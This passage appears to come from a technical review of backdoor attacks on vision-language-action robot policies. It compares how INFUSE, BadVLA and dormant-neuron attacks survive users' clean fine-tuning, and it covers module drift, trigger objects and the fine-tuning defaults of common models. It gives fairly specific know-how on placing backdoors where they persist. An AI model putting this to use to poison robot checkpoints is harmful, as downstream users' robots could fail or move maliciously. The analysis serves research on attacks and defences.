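The measures also describe how clean models change. If a weight matters only when a blue mug is in view, its Fisher value will be near zero on data without mugs, even if the backdoor depends on it. Low drift in a module is a reason to expect a backdoor there to last, but confirming this requires planting one and fine-tuning the model.

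### Backdoors confined to the stable parts

INFUSE does this by training only the stable modules on the poisoned data while freezing the others. The user then fine-tunes the resulting checkpoint on clean data from different environments. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on three VLAs and on a physical robot.

The table shows averages after clean fine-tuning. SpatialVLA, an open VLA with about 4 billion parameters, was tested on four SimplerEnv tasks with the simulated WidowX arm.

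| Test | Clean model, no trigger | INFUSE model, no trigger | BadVLA: ASR | INFUSE: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B on LIBERO | 96.4% | 95.0% | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5 on LIBERO | 96.8% | 90.7% | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA on SimplerEnv | 42.7% | 40.8% | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| Physical Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 36.6% | 79.8% |

INFUSE beat BadVLA by at least 40 points in every setting. This consistency is useful evidence because the three VLAs differ in design. For instance, π0.5 has no separate joint-position layer, so its result can't depend on freezing one.

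The attack also reduced ordinary success most in π0.5, by about six percentage points on average and nearly nine on LIBERO-Goal. A user might notice the drop if they had a clean copy for comparison, but would otherwise have little reason to suspect anything at 90% success.

In the SimplerEnv test, the clean model completed fewer than 30% of trials on three of the four tasks, which makes an attack's effect harder to measure. The fourth task, putting an eggplant in a yellow basket, is more convincing than the other three together. The clean model always succeeded at it. The INFUSE model succeeded 96% of the time without the trigger and never with it in view, while BadVLA's model still succeeded 44% of the time with the trigger present.

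For the physical test, Zhou and colleagues used a Franka Research 3, an arm with seven joints, and three tabletop tasks.

| Task | INFUSE model, no trigger | INFUSE model, trigger present | INFUSE: ASR | BadVLA: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock over a bottle | 44% | 8% | 78.6% | 27.0% |
| Cover with a towel | 23% | 6% | 71.9% | 25.0% |
| Pick up and place in a box | 18% | 2% | 88.9% | 57.7% |

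All the success rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 trials for each figure. If so, the drop on every task is too large to be chance, though the robot was unreliable to begin with. The drop is clearest on the bottle task, where the success rate fell by 36 percentage points when the mug appeared. Lighting, camera noise and imprecise movement could have weakened a backdoor that worked in simulation, but they evidently did not weaken this one enough to make it safe.

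*TrustVLA*, from a separate group, also provides some independent support. It reproduced INFUSE from its published protocol to get poisoned models for testing its own defence. It tested the model on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object before and after clean fine-tuning, and the robot failed all 500 triggered trials each time. Without the trigger, the success rate went from 96.6% before fine-tuning to 97.6% after on LIBERO-Spatial, and from 99.0% to 98.0% on LIBERO-Object. The fine-tuned models also failed every triggered trial on the other two suites.

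Zero successes in 500 trials puts the true success rate below about 1%, so the failure clearly persists. But a backdoor can weaken while the success rate stays at zero, and Zhou and colleagues found a sign of this when they plotted the path of the robot's gripper with the trigger present. Clean fine-tuning partly corrected the path, although it was still visibly wrong.

### Moving the same backdoor to other parts

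INFUSE's high scores could come from trigger objects that the model retains more easily, or from better poisoned data, rather than from the stable location of the backdoor. The strongest evidence for the location comes from an ablation, an experiment that changes one element of a method and keeps the rest. Zhou and colleagues planted backdoors in different parts of OpenVLA-7B and fine-tuned each model on the four LIBERO suites.

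| Modules the attacker trained | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | Average ASR | Range of ASR across suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable modules only | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 91.3–99.9% |
| Whole model | 92.2% | 53.3% | 42.2% | 25.7–61.1% |
| Most-changed modules only | 85.3% | 82.9% | 10.8% | 3.8–18.4% |

The most informative comparison is between attacking only the stable modules and attacking the whole model. Both attacks train the entire backbone, but only the whole-model attack also trains the action head and the joint-position layer, which hold a small share of the weights. Leaving those two parts out of the attack more than doubled the ASR after fine-tuning.

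A plausible explanation is that training puts the backdoor wherever it is easiest to learn. The action head directly controls the robot's movements, so when an attacker trains the whole model, much of the malicious response may end up there, where the user's fine-tuning will later overwrite it. If the attacker freezes the action head, the backbone has to produce the whole effect. Swapping a clean action head into the fully poisoned model before any fine-tuning would test this explanation by showing how much of the backdoor disappears.

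The whole-model result is also relevant to the claim that backdoors survive wherever they are. When the backdoor had no special placement, the robot completed an average of 53% of its tasks with the trigger in view, compared with 3% for the stable placement. The backdoor was much weaker but far from erased, since the same robot completed 92% of tasks without the trigger.

Huang and colleagues saw a much smaller loss, but they fine-tuned on tasks the model already knew, whereas the INFUSE test used new suites. The two results can both be right, because a model that learns more during fine-tuning should lose more of its backdoor.

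The average ASR of 10.8% for the most-changed modules probably overstates how much of the backdoor survived. On LIBERO-Object, the model completed 76.0% of tasks without the trigger and 77.5% with it, so the trigger did no harm. The ASR was still 15.3% because the formula compares the model's success under the trigger with that of a clean model, and this model had become worse at everything. If a damaged model completes a fraction $r$ of the tasks a clean one would, with or without the trigger, its ASR is $r(1-r)$. At $r = 0.78$, that gives about 17% for a trigger that does nothing. Across all four suites, the trigger lowered success by only 2.5 points on average.

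It is less certain that fine-tuning erased this backdoor, because the ablation gives scores only after the user's clean fine-tuning, and the backdoor may never have worked well. The joint-position layer receives no camera images, so it can't detect a mug. The action head receives only what the frozen backbone passes on, and a backbone trained for ordinary tasks may pass on little about an irrelevant mug in the corner. Testing the same model before clean fine-tuning would show whether the backdoor worked at that point.

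More broadly, the ablation doesn't prove that low drift protects a backdoor, because the stable modules are also the ones that process images and instructions. They may retain a backdoor better because they can learn to recognise the trigger reliably, regardless of how little they change later. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare locations within the backbone, such as two groups of language-model layers that can both detect the mug but drift by different amounts.

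BadVLA gives some reason to doubt that placing a backdoor in a stable module is enough for it to survive fine-tuning. In the original OpenVLA experiments, the attack first alters the projector, a module that Zhou and colleagues classify as stable, yet the backdoor lost most of its effect in their fine-tuning.

The two attacks may differ in persistence because they depend on the rest of the model in different ways. BadVLA relies on later layers being unable to handle the displaced features of a triggered image, and the user's training could gradually make those layers better at handling them. INFUSE trains the backbone to connect the mug with a particular wrong action. Attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives to each part of an image, are consistent with this explanation. After clean fine-tuning, models with the earlier attacks gave much less weight to the trigger, while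 the INFUSE model still focused on it. These maps are only illustrations, and attention to an object doesn't show that the object caused the action, but they suggest that persistence depends on the kind of response the attacker stores as well as where it is stored.

The ablation shows that the choice of modules makes a very large difference, at least for OpenVLA on LIBERO. It provides good but incomplete evidence that drift is the reason.

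### Hiding a backdoor in little-used neurons

Chen and colleagues make a related claim about individual neurons, the units whose outputs make up a layer's activations, rather than whole modules. Some neurons in OpenVLA are almost inactive during ordinary tasks. One version of ATAAT confines the backdoor to the weights of these "dormant" neurons and keeps the rest of the model fixed.

By their threshold, dormant neurons account for about 1.8% of the parameters the attacker could train, rising from 0.5% in the early layers of the language model to 2.1% in the middle and 3.2% in the deepest layers. INFUSE, by contrast, trains nearly the whole backbone. Both modules that are stable on average and modules that change a lot can contain a mix of heavily used and silent neurons.

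Their argument for persistence is that later clean training mostly updates active neurons. Weights attached to silent ones should receive very little correction and keep the backdoor intact. Part of this follows from how training works. If a neuron with activation $h$ feeds the next layer through a weight $v$, the gradient for that weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = h\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the error signal coming back from the next layer. When $h$ is close to zero on the user's data, so is the gradient, and clean examples give the model almost no reason to change $v$.

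The gradients of the weights leading into the neuron depend instead on how sharply its output would respond to a change in its input, and a nearly silent neuron can still respond. AdamW, a common fine-tuning algorithm and the one Chen and colleagues used, can also undo some of the protection. It divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so a weight with tiny but consistent gradients can move nearly as far as one with large gradients. A neuron that was silent on the attacker's sample of tasks may also become active on a new user's robot, though the researchers think this unlikely under natural changes in the data.

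Chen and colleagues show that a backdoor can fit into a small set of quiet neurons, but they report no attack scores after further clean fine-tuning to support the claim that it would stay there. Their success rates for this version, 72.5% on LIBERO-Spatial and 74.8% on LIBERO-Object, are for the model before any such fine-tuning.

Another of their results suggests that the dormant neurons are less separate from normal behaviour than the argument requires. If they played no part in it, retraining them would not change performance on ordinary tasks. But on LIBERO-Spatial, the attacked model completed 78.1% of tasks without the trigger, against 91.5% for a clean model. Retraining the dormant neurons apparently affected ordinary tasks, so training on ordinary tasks could plausibly affect those neurons. A direct test would be to fine-tune this model on a new task suite and compare it with one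 whose backdoor occupies an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

### Fixed triggers and fixed behaviour

Zhou and colleagues have so far shown that INFUSE makes a fairly simple kind of backdoor persist. They acknowledge that the attacker chooses a trigger object and a target behaviour in advance, and that neither changes with the situation. They leave other model architectures to future work, along with triggers that change over time or depend on the user's instruction.

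INFUSE's project page describes the attack as effective "even with arbitrary user fine-tuning", but the experiments only test whether a familiar object still makes the robot fail. A backdoor triggered by a particular instruction, or one whose action depended on the objects on the table, would need more of the model's ordinary skills to keep working together after fine-tuning. Putting the backdoor in the stable modules might also protect the connections between those skills, but the experiments don't test that.

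## Which parts of the model fine-tuning changes, and why two papers disagree

How much clean training weakens a backdoor as a side effect depends on what the clean data have in common with the trigger and on which weights the user's recipe trains. A policy small enough to work out by hand illustrates the first factor.

### A policy with two weights

Suppose a policy reads two numbers from the scene and outputs one, say how many centimetres to move the gripper. The first input is 1 whenever the task object is in view. The second measures how strongly the trigger appears, from 0 to 1. The policy multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so its output is $w\cdot x$. Training reduces the squared error against the wanted output $y$:

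$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w\cdot x - y)^2, \qquad \nabla_w L = (w\cdot x - y)\,x$$

With learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent is therefore

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(w\cdot x - y)\,x$$

The bracketed term is a single number, the size of the error, so every update is a multiple of the input. If the trigger input is zero in all the clean data, training on that data never changes the trigger's weight.

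Suppose the downloaded weights are (1, 5), where the 5 is the backdoor. The user trains on the clean input (1, 0) with a target output of 2, and later adds a second clean input, (1, 0.5), with the same target.

| Stage | Weights | Output for clean input (1, 0) | Output for triggered input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded checkpoint | (1, 5) | 1 | 6 |
| After training on (1, 0) | (2, 5) | 2 | 7 |
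| After training on (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The first round of training teaches the task perfectly but leaves the backdoor unchanged. The trigger still adds 5 to the output, so the robot moves 7 cm when it should move 2 cm.

The second example removes the backdoor completely, even though it doesn't contain the full trigger. It might be a scene with a bowl that looks somewhat like the attacker's mug. To output 2 for both examples, the policy needs $w_1 = 2$ and $w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 = 2$, so $w_2$ must be 0.

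Removal can be slow, though. Gradient descent corrects errors in different directions at speeds given by the eigenvalues of $\sum x x^\top$, a matrix built from the clean inputs. For these two examples, the eigenvalues are about 2.13 and 0.12. The slow direction consists almost entirely of the trigger's weight, so the backdoor fades about 18 times more slowly than the error that training corrects fastest. If the second example were (1, 0.1), the ratio would be about 400. A user who stops training when the robot performs well could easily leave much of the backdoor in place.

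### Partial erosion in a deep network

A similar rule holds for each weight matrix inside a large network. Suppose a layer multiplies incoming features $h$ by a matrix $W$, and let $\delta$ be the error signal coming back from later layers. A step of gradient descent subtracts $\eta\,\delta h^\top$ from $W$. For any other set of features $z$, this changes the layer's response by

$$\Delta(Wz) = -\eta\,\delta\,(h\cdot z)$$

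If $z$ is the part of the features that the trigger contributes, the dot product $h\cdot z$ measures how much $z$ overlaps with the features $h$ of an ordinary scene. With no overlap, fine-tuning on that scene leaves the layer's response to the trigger unchanged. But features in a trained network usually overlap. A mug used as a trigger activates features for curved edges and handles, which kettles and cups also activate, so training on those objects can alter the response to the mug. Fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, so the trigger may no longer produce the features the backdoor relies on.

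This counts against Huang and colleagues' suggestion that merging a backdoor into the model's ordinary weights helps preserve it. All else equal, fine-tuning should change a backdoor more if it shares those weights. Low overlap between the features that reach the shared weights in clean scenes and in triggered scenes would protect it.

The choice of optimiser also matters, because AdamW's updates are not proportional to the input. On a clean input of (1, 0.1), plain gradient descent changes the second weight a tenth as much as the first, while AdamW's first step changes both by about the same amount. A clean input that faintly resembles the trigger can therefore have more effect than the simple derivation suggests.

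LoRA breaks the rule in another way. In the two-weight policy, LoRA would keep (1, 5) fixed and add $b\,a$, where $a$ starts as a random pair of numbers and $b$ starts at zero. If $a$ is (1, 1) and, for simplicity, stays there, training on the clean input (1, 0) sets $b$ to 1, so the weights become (2, 6) and the triggered output rises to 8. If $a$ is (1, −1), the weights become (2, 4) and the triggered output is 6. The clean data determine the change to the first weight, but the change to the second also depends on the random starting values of $a$, so the backdoor could get stronger or weaker.

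Weight decay shrinks every trainable weight slightly at each step. It is the only common part of fine-tuning that weakens a backdoor regardless of the training data, but at ordinary settings its direct effect is tiny. One user's published *train config* for π0.5 has a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate that peaks at 0.000025, with a decay schedule of 30,000 steps. Each step shrinks a weight by at most a fraction equal to the weight decay times the peak learning rate, which adds up to less than 0.75% over 30,000 steps. A trigger weight of 5 would still be above 4.96, and halving it would take about 2.8 million steps at the peak learning rate. With LoRA, weight decay acts only on the added matrices, so it pulls the model back towards the downloaded weights, which contain the backdoor.

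Longer training therefore helps mainly when the clean data overlap with the trigger, and even then it has diminishing returns as the errors shrink.

### What the standard recipes train

How much a user's fine-tuning can change each part of the model depends heavily on the recipe. Most users probably start with the developers' defaults, which vary widely.

OpenVLA's LoRA option adds matrices throughout the backbone and creates no new modules. According to *pi05-so100-diverse*, a model card that compares several recipes, OpenVLA-OFT also uses LoRA for the backbone, but the user has to train its new action head and joint-position layer in full.

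According to Hugging Face's documentation, its open-source robotics library, LeRobot, trains every parameter of π0.5 by default, including the vision encoder. LoRA is optional in LeRobot, and Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning with PEFT* describes it for policies such as SmolVLA and π0.

SmolVLA's defaults are almost the opposite. D-Robotics' *Add SmolVLA (#1175)*, a mirror of the code change that added the model to LeRobot, freezes the whole vision-language backbone and trains only the action expert and the layer that feeds in the robot's joint state. Arm's *Fine-tune SmolVLA for an SO-101 pick-and-place task on an NVIDIA DGX Spark* similarly freezes the vision encoder and trains the action expert and projection layers.

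The parts that fine-tuning trains in GR00T, NVIDIA's family of VLAs for humanoid and other robots, differ between versions and between sets of instructions. NVIDIA's *Isaac GR00T N1.6 Fine-Tuning* describes a default that trains the action head and the projectors, with options to train the vision encoder and language model too. For the next version, NVIDIA's *Policy Post-Training (GR00T N1.7)* gives instructions that freeze the language model but train the vision encoder, and recommends this for better results. Yet *GR00T N1.7*, a model card for a version that someone outside NVIDIA adapted to a two-armed robot, describes the "native" recipe as freezing the entire backbone. The sample command in the release announcement by NVIDIA (2026) doesn't specify whether to train the vision encoder or the language model, so anyone who copies it gets the software's defaults.

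| Recipe | Vision encoder | Language model | Action head |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA with LoRA | Original weights fixed, small matrices added | Original weights fixed, small matrices added | None |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Original weights fixed, small matrices added | Original weights fixed, small matrices added | New, trained in full |
| π0.5 in LeRobot | Trained in full | Trained in full | Trained in full |
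| SmolVLA in LeRobot | Frozen | Frozen | Trained in full |
| GR00T N1.6, default | Frozen | Frozen | Trained in full |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA tutorial | Trained in full | Frozen | Trained in full |

Training length also differs. NVIDIA's N1.6 guide uses 2,000 training steps, which take less than half an hour on its recommended machine. The N1.7 tutorial uses 20,000 steps, which take about four to eight hours on eight GPUs.

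A backdoor in the backbone seems most likely to survive fine-tuning under the SmolVLA and GR00T N1.6 defaults, which leave the backbone unchanged. It could still fail, because the action head has to turn the backbone's features into the wrong movement, and the user retrains that head. BadVLA's design seems well suited to these defaults because the perception module that holds its backdoor would stay frozen. However, none of the attack papers tested persistence on SmolVLA or GR00T, so this is a prediction from how the fine-tuning recipes work.

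The N1.7 tutorial recipe's effect on a backdoor is harder to predict. The recipe freezes the language model but retrains the vision encoder, which has to recognise the trigger. A backdoor that depends on both components could fail if either changes.

### Blocking the action head's gradients

Even when a backbone is trainable, the robot's action errors may not change its weights. Physical Intelligence pretrained π0.5 with knowledge insulation, according to the company's *openpi* code repository. The action expert takes the backbone's internal features as input, but training stops the expert's gradients before they reach the backbone. The action loss therefore contributes nothing to $\delta$ in the layer formula above for any backbone weight.

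The backbone continues to learn by another route. Fontaine blog, which summarises the research behind the technique, explains that the backbone learns to predict actions as discrete tokens while the action expert learns to produce continuous movements. The same summary gives two results that help show what the gradients do:

- Freezing a backbone that had never trained on robot actions gave 0% success, because it had no features useful for control.
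- Blocking the expert's gradients recovered about 35 percentage points of the robot's ability to follow instructions.

The second result suggests that gradients from an action expert can damage skills the backbone has already learned. They might also damage a backdoor in the backbone, although following instructions is a much broader skill than responding to one mug. If they do, a technique meant to protect useful skills from fine-tuning would also protect a backdoor.

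Whether the backbone changes during a user's own training depends on the software. The openpi code supports only the continuous, flow-matching action head for π0.5. If an implementation trains only on the flow-matching loss and blocks its gradients from reaching the backbone, the backbone stays exactly as downloaded. If it lets the gradients through, every layer of the backbone can change.

LeRobot's documentation says to expect the latter, since all parameters train. By default, OpenTau, an independent implementation of π0.5, stops the action loss from reaching the backbone and freezes the vision encoder. The language model can still change if the user adds another training objective, such as predicting action tokens. Two users could therefore fine-tune the same poisoned π0.5 checkpoint on the same recordings and change its weights by very different amounts.

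### How much of the drift gap comes from the recipe

These differences complicate INFUSE's central observation, the 100- to 1,000-fold gap in drift between modules. Zhou and colleagues call the modules that change least "fine-tune-insensitive", but in OpenVLA their small change could be largely due to the fine-tuning recipe rather than the modules themselves.

A drift measurement that includes an action head and a joint-position layer must come from a version of OpenVLA with the OFT additions. In the usual OFT recipe, those two modules start from random values and are trained in full, while the backbone changes only through LoRA. We would therefore expect the head to drift much more than the backbone, even if both were equally important for the new task.

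The measured gap is finite, so the backbone must have changed somewhat. Either the researchers trained its weights directly or they counted the LoRA matrices as part of it. The project page doesn't say which they did, or whether the action head started from random values.

Full fine-tuning alone could produce a gap at the bottom of the reported range. With AdamW, weights in different modules tend to take steps of roughly similar size when they share a learning rate, but they can end up at very different distances from where they started. A weight that moves steadily in one direction for $T$ steps travels about $T$ step lengths, whereas one that moves back and forth at random ends up only about $\sqrt{T}$ away. Over 10,000 steps, the ratio is 100, which would account for the bottom of the range if the head learns steadily and the backbone mostly moves back and forth at random. A ratio of 1,000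 would take about a million steps, so some other cause, such as LoRA or a random starting point, seems likely at the top of the range.

The same uncertainty affects the ablation, in which a backdoor confined to the most-changed modules had almost no effect after fine-tuning. If the user's run kept the attacker's action head and retrained it, the experiment shows that training overwrote the backdoor. If the run replaced the head with a new one, the backdoor disappeared along with the module that held it. Only the first case would be evidence about drift, though both could happen to a real user, and users who need a different action space often have to replace the head.

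π0.5 could provide a useful check, because a user with a compatible robot can keep its action expert. If Zhou and colleagues trained all of its weights, as LeRobot does by default, then INFUSE's 85.9% ASR on that model can't be the result of LoRA protecting the backbone. If they used LoRA or blocked the action gradients, the score says much less about what happens in full fine-tuning.

None of this makes the backdoor less dangerous to someone who uses a fine-tuning recipe that leaves it intact, but it limits how far the result generalises, because a module whose weights hardly change under LoRA may change a lot under full fine-tuning. To separate the two explanations, researchers could start from a checkpoint with a trained action head, fine-tune every module in full at the same learning rate, and measure drift again.

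### Two tests of the same attack

The fine-tuning recipe may also explain the most direct conflict in this literature. BadVLA reports that its backdoor survived fine-tuning almost intact, while INFUSE reports that BadVLA's backdoor lost most of its effect, even though both papers used versions of OpenVLA and tasks from LIBERO.

| | BadVLA's own test | INFUSE's test of BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | OpenVLA versions already fine-tuned on one LIBERO suite | OpenVLA-7B base model |
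| Data for planting the backdoor | The same suite | LIBERO-90 |
| Data for clean fine-tuning | Each of the other three suites | The four smaller suites |
| Trigger | Probably a block of pixels added to the image | Probably an object, such as a blue mug |
| Modules frozen in clean fine-tuning | Not stated | Not stated on the project page |
| Steps and learning rate in clean fine-tuning | Not stated | Not stated on the project page |
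| Average ASR afterwards | 93% | 31.7% |

The appendix of the *BadVLA* preprint lists the frozen modules, number of steps and learning rate for both stages of the attack, but not for the later fine-tuning on new suites. The instructions for its public code also lack commands for the persistence test, though they include commands for both attack stages and for evaluation.

It is also not safe to assume that the researchers reused their published settings, because those exist in two versions. The code instructions use a learning rate ten times higher for the clean second stage than the appendix does, and a longer first stage. Zhou and colleagues had not released their code as of February 2026, when their project page listed it as "coming soon".

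#### The projector

A frozen projector seems the most likely explanation. BadVLA's backdoor sits in the projector, which the attack's second stage keeps frozen. Someone adapting the finished model to another suite could rerun the second-stage script with new data, and the projector would stay frozen. A user following an ordinary OpenVLA recipe would have no reason to freeze it.

There is already good evidence that the backdoor can survive long clean training while the projector is frozen. The attack's second stage lasts tens of thousands of steps, and the trigger works almost perfectly at the end.

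The backdoor also depends heavily on the projector keeping clean and triggered features apart. *BadVLA* reports that removing the part of the training objective that separates them cut the average ASR from 98.8% to 1.2%. The attack could therefore lose much of its effect if a user's training made the two sets of features similar again.

INFUSE measured little drift in the projector, but this explanation could still hold because small changes may be enough to undo the backdoor. BadVLA trains the projector with a low-rank update, so the backdoor is itself a fairly constrained change to that module. Neither paper shows how much change would undo it.

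The later layers could also contribute to the loss. BadVLA leaves a cosine similarity of 0.21 between clean and triggered features. If the features have equal length, the layer formula implies that a correction learned from the clean features changes the layer's response to the triggered features 21% as much as its response to the clean ones. This calculation covers one layer, and a full VLA has dozens, but it shows that some of the correction could carry over even if the projector never changed.

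#### The trigger

BadVLA's preprint doesn't specify which trigger its persistence test used. Elsewhere, it reports results for three triggers: a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. The models' clean success rates before the persistence test exactly match those for the pixel block and differ from those for the other two, so the test likely used the block.

INFUSE uses real objects as triggers. It compares both attacks with one set of scores for a clean model tested with the trigger present, which suggests that its BadVLA models used the same object.

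A synthetic block should be easier to preserve as a trigger than an object, because it resembles nothing in the clean recordings. It is like the trigger input that stays at zero in the two-weight example. An object shares shapes, colours and textures with other things on the table, and it appears at different distances and angles. Some LIBERO-10 tasks involve ordinary mugs, so clean data from that suite could act like the example (1, 0.5) and train the model not to treat a mug as a trigger.

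The results for individual suites don't support that last idea very well. In the INFUSE paper's π0.5 tests, BadVLA's lowest ASR was on LIBERO-Object, where the robot handles groceries. If mugs in the clean data were the main cause, LIBERO-10 should have had the lowest ASR. General overlap between the trigger and other objects could still matter. BadVLA's red mug had ASRs of 96% to 100% before any further fine-tuning, but the preprint doesn't include results for it afterwards.

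#### The starting checkpoint

According to the code instructions, BadVLA's attack on LIBERO-Goal starts from a version of OpenVLA-OFT already fine-tuned on that suite, so the model's action head and joint-position layer are fully trained before the attack begins. The researchers can keep both when they move the poisoned model to another suite.

The INFUSE test starts earlier, from a general base model. If fine-tuning that model required training a new action head, the early stages would be much more disruptive. A head with random weights produces large errors, and until it improves, the gradients it sends into the backbone carry little useful information. Those gradients could disturb the features BadVLA relies on. This is plausible because blocking action gradients helped in π0.5, but that doesn't show it happened in the INFUSE test.

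BadVLA is also designed for an attacker who controls the last stage of training, whereas Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor before the user's main round of training. A weaker result in this setting is relevant to anyone who downloads a base checkpoint, but it isn't a failed replication of BadVLA's original experiment.

#### The amount of training

More steps or a higher learning rate would let the weights move further, so either could explain a lower ASR. A tenfold difference in learning rate, like the one between BadVLA's appendix and its code instructions, could easily matter. Without the settings for the two persistence tests, we can't tell which test was more severe.

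The choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the conflict. BadVLA's models had to learn each new suite from scratch, which should have produced large errors and many updates that could erode the backdoor. INFUSE's models had already trained on 90 varied LIBERO tasks before moving to the smaller suites. If the amount of new learning determined how much the backdoor eroded, BadVLA's test should have shown at least as much erosion as INFUSE's, but it showed far less.

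A fairly small experiment could resolve most of this. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of one BadVLA checkpoint on the same clean data, with the projector frozen in one and trainable in the other, and do this for both a pixel-block trigger and a mug trigger. If the ASR stayed above 90% with the projector frozen and fell towards 30% with it trainable, both papers' figures could be right. If it fell whether or not the projector was frozen, but only for the mug, the trigger would be the better explanation. If it stayed high in all four cases, the starting checkpoint and the training settings would be the next things to check.

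## When the user's robot, cameras and tasks differ from the attacker's

In almost every experiment so far, the attacker and the user have used the same simulated arm. Someone who downloads a base checkpoint may have a different arm, or two arms, or may mount the cameras elsewhere. Some of these differences require replacing parts of the model. The table sorts the published persistence tests by what changes between planting the backdoor and fine-tuning.

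| What changes | Persistence tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the removal of poisoned data | An and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |
| Tasks, with the same robot | *BadVLA*; Zhou and colleagues with OpenVLA and π0.5; *TrustVLA*'s reproduction of INFUSE; Sun and colleagues' change of suite |
| Scenes or cameras | Sun and colleagues' removal of a camera; Zhou and colleagues with a physical Franka arm |
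| Robot, with a similar action space | Zhou and colleagues with SpatialVLA |
| Robot, with a different action space | None |

Two robots have similar action spaces if the same list of numbers controls both, such as the seven numbers OpenVLA uses to move a gripper. A robot with a second arm, a hand with separate fingers or a wheeled base needs more numbers, or numbers with different meanings. There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning when the action space changes in this way.

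### How far INFUSE's robot tests go

For the physical test, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned OpenVLA-OFT for a Franka Research 3 with one external camera. They describe the result as transfer from simulation to the real world, so the backdoor presumably came from LIBERO. LIBERO simulates a Franka Panda, the Research 3's predecessor, which has the same seven-joint layout. The test used new images, lighting and objects, but nearly the same robot.

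The INFUSE paper describes planting backdoors on LIBERO-90, then fine-tuning SpatialVLA on BridgeData, a collection of real recordings from a WidowX arm. In the SimplerEnv test, the SpatialVLA backdoor still had an ASR of 91.7%. If it was also planted on LIBERO-90, as that description implies, it survived a change to a different make of arm.

This move is easier than it sounds. The WidowX has six joints and the Franka seven, but on both arms the model outputs a change in the gripper's position and rotation and a command to open or close, and the robot's own controller works out the joint movements. The model was also familiar with the WidowX before the attack, because SpatialVLA's pretraining data included BridgeData. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) similarly caution that when a benchmark for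 ordinary skills overlaps with the pretraining data, good retention may only mean that the model has reactivated something it memorised.

INFUSE's choice of stable modules has the same limit. Zhou and colleagues measured drift in OpenVLA-OFT after fine-tuning on the four small LIBERO suites and on real-world trajectories. A backbone that barely changes when the model learns new tasks for one arm might change much more when it has to coordinate two arms.

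### What a new action space does to the model

Moving from one arm to two roughly doubles the length of each action. The main model families handle this differently.

| Model | What happens when the action space changes | What remains of the attacker's action layers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | The user trains a new action head and joint-position layer, sized for the new robot | Nothing |
| π0.5, in the openpi code | Every action has 32 slots, and the software fills the unused ones with zeros | The whole action expert |
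| GR00T | Each type of robot has its own small input and output layers, so a new robot gets a fresh set | The large shared network between those layers |
| Octo, a small open policy from 2024 | The user attaches a new head, and new input layers if needed, to the pretrained transformer | Nothing in the head |

OpenVLA-OFT's head for a single arm outputs seven values per timestep. Kim and colleagues also ran the model on ALOHA, a two-armed robot whose actions each have 14 values. The seven-value head wouldn't fit that robot, so any backdoor in the head would be lost.

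π0.5 loses nothing in this way, but a slot can change its meaning. The value that opens the gripper on one robot might bend a joint on another. An attacker's stored sequence of numbers could therefore survive intact and produce a completely different movement.

### Why a new head should hurt targeted backdoors more

No experiment has tested how a backdoor responds to a new action space, so what follows is inference from how the models work.

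Suppose the backbone sends features $h$ to the action head in an ordinary scene, and the trigger adds a disturbance $d$ to them. If the head simply multiplies its input by a matrix $A$, the triggered action is

$$A(h+d) = Ah + Ad$$

For a targeted backdoor, the attacker trains the backbone so that the old head turns $h+d$ into the chosen action $y^*$. The user's new head, $A'$, learns only to turn $h$ into the correct action for the user's robot. When the trigger is in view, the new head outputs the correct action plus an error, $A'd$. Nothing in the user's training steers this error toward the attacker's chosen action, but the robot still fails if the error is large enough.

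The size of the effect depends on which features the trigger shifts. If it shifts the features that encode where a bowl is, a new head that has learned to reach for bowls will reach to the wrong place. If it shifts features that never vary in the user's clean data, the new head's response depends mostly on its random starting weights and may be weak. Real action heads are more complicated than a single matrix and can behave erratically on unfamiliar features, which makes failure more likely in either case.

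INFUSE trains the backbone while the old head stays frozen, so the backbone learns features that that head turns into the malicious action. With a new head, the trigger would probably no longer produce that specific action, though it might still make the policy fail. BadVLA depends less on the old head because it has no chosen action to preserve. In its second stage, retraining the later layers on clean data doesn't stop the trigger from working. This is some evidence that the backdoor could survive a new head, but it is indirect because the retrained layers start from trained weights and keep the same action space.

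It is unclear whether the simulated users in the INFUSE tests on OpenVLA started with a new head. If they did, the attack success rate of 95.3% shows that a disturbance can survive replacing the head, at least when the new one has the same seven outputs.

#### The same output can mean a different movement

Even with no new layers, a targeted action can change because VLAs usually output scaled numbers. The software converts each one to physical units using the range of movements in the user's data:

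$$a = q_{01} + \frac{\hat a + 1}{2}\,(q_{99} - q_{01})$$

Here $\hat a$ is the model's output, usually between −1 and 1, $a$ is the physical movement, and $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that movement in the data. If the attacker's recordings range from −5 to 5 cm per step, an output of 1 means 5 cm. If the user's range from −1 to 1 cm, the same output means 1 cm. A backdoor that survives fine-tuning unchanged would therefore move the user's arm a fifth as far as the attacker's.

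Zhu and colleagues found that this scaling also matters for ordinary skills. They fine-tuned π0.5 on one task after another and got the best results when they kept the first task's ranges throughout. Using different ranges for each task disrupted the transfer of skills between tasks. A user who recalculates the ranges for a new robot may disrupt a targeted backdoor in the same way.

The main exception is a backdoor that freezes the arm. If actions describe changes in position, zero means "don't move" on almost any robot, so the backdoor could keep its meaning. With absolute joint angles, an all-zero action is a particular posture that differs from robot to robot. For ordinary skills, *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) found higher success during fine-tuning with relative movements than with absolute positions, because relative movements centre on zero in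 every dataset while absolute positions shift from one dataset to the next.

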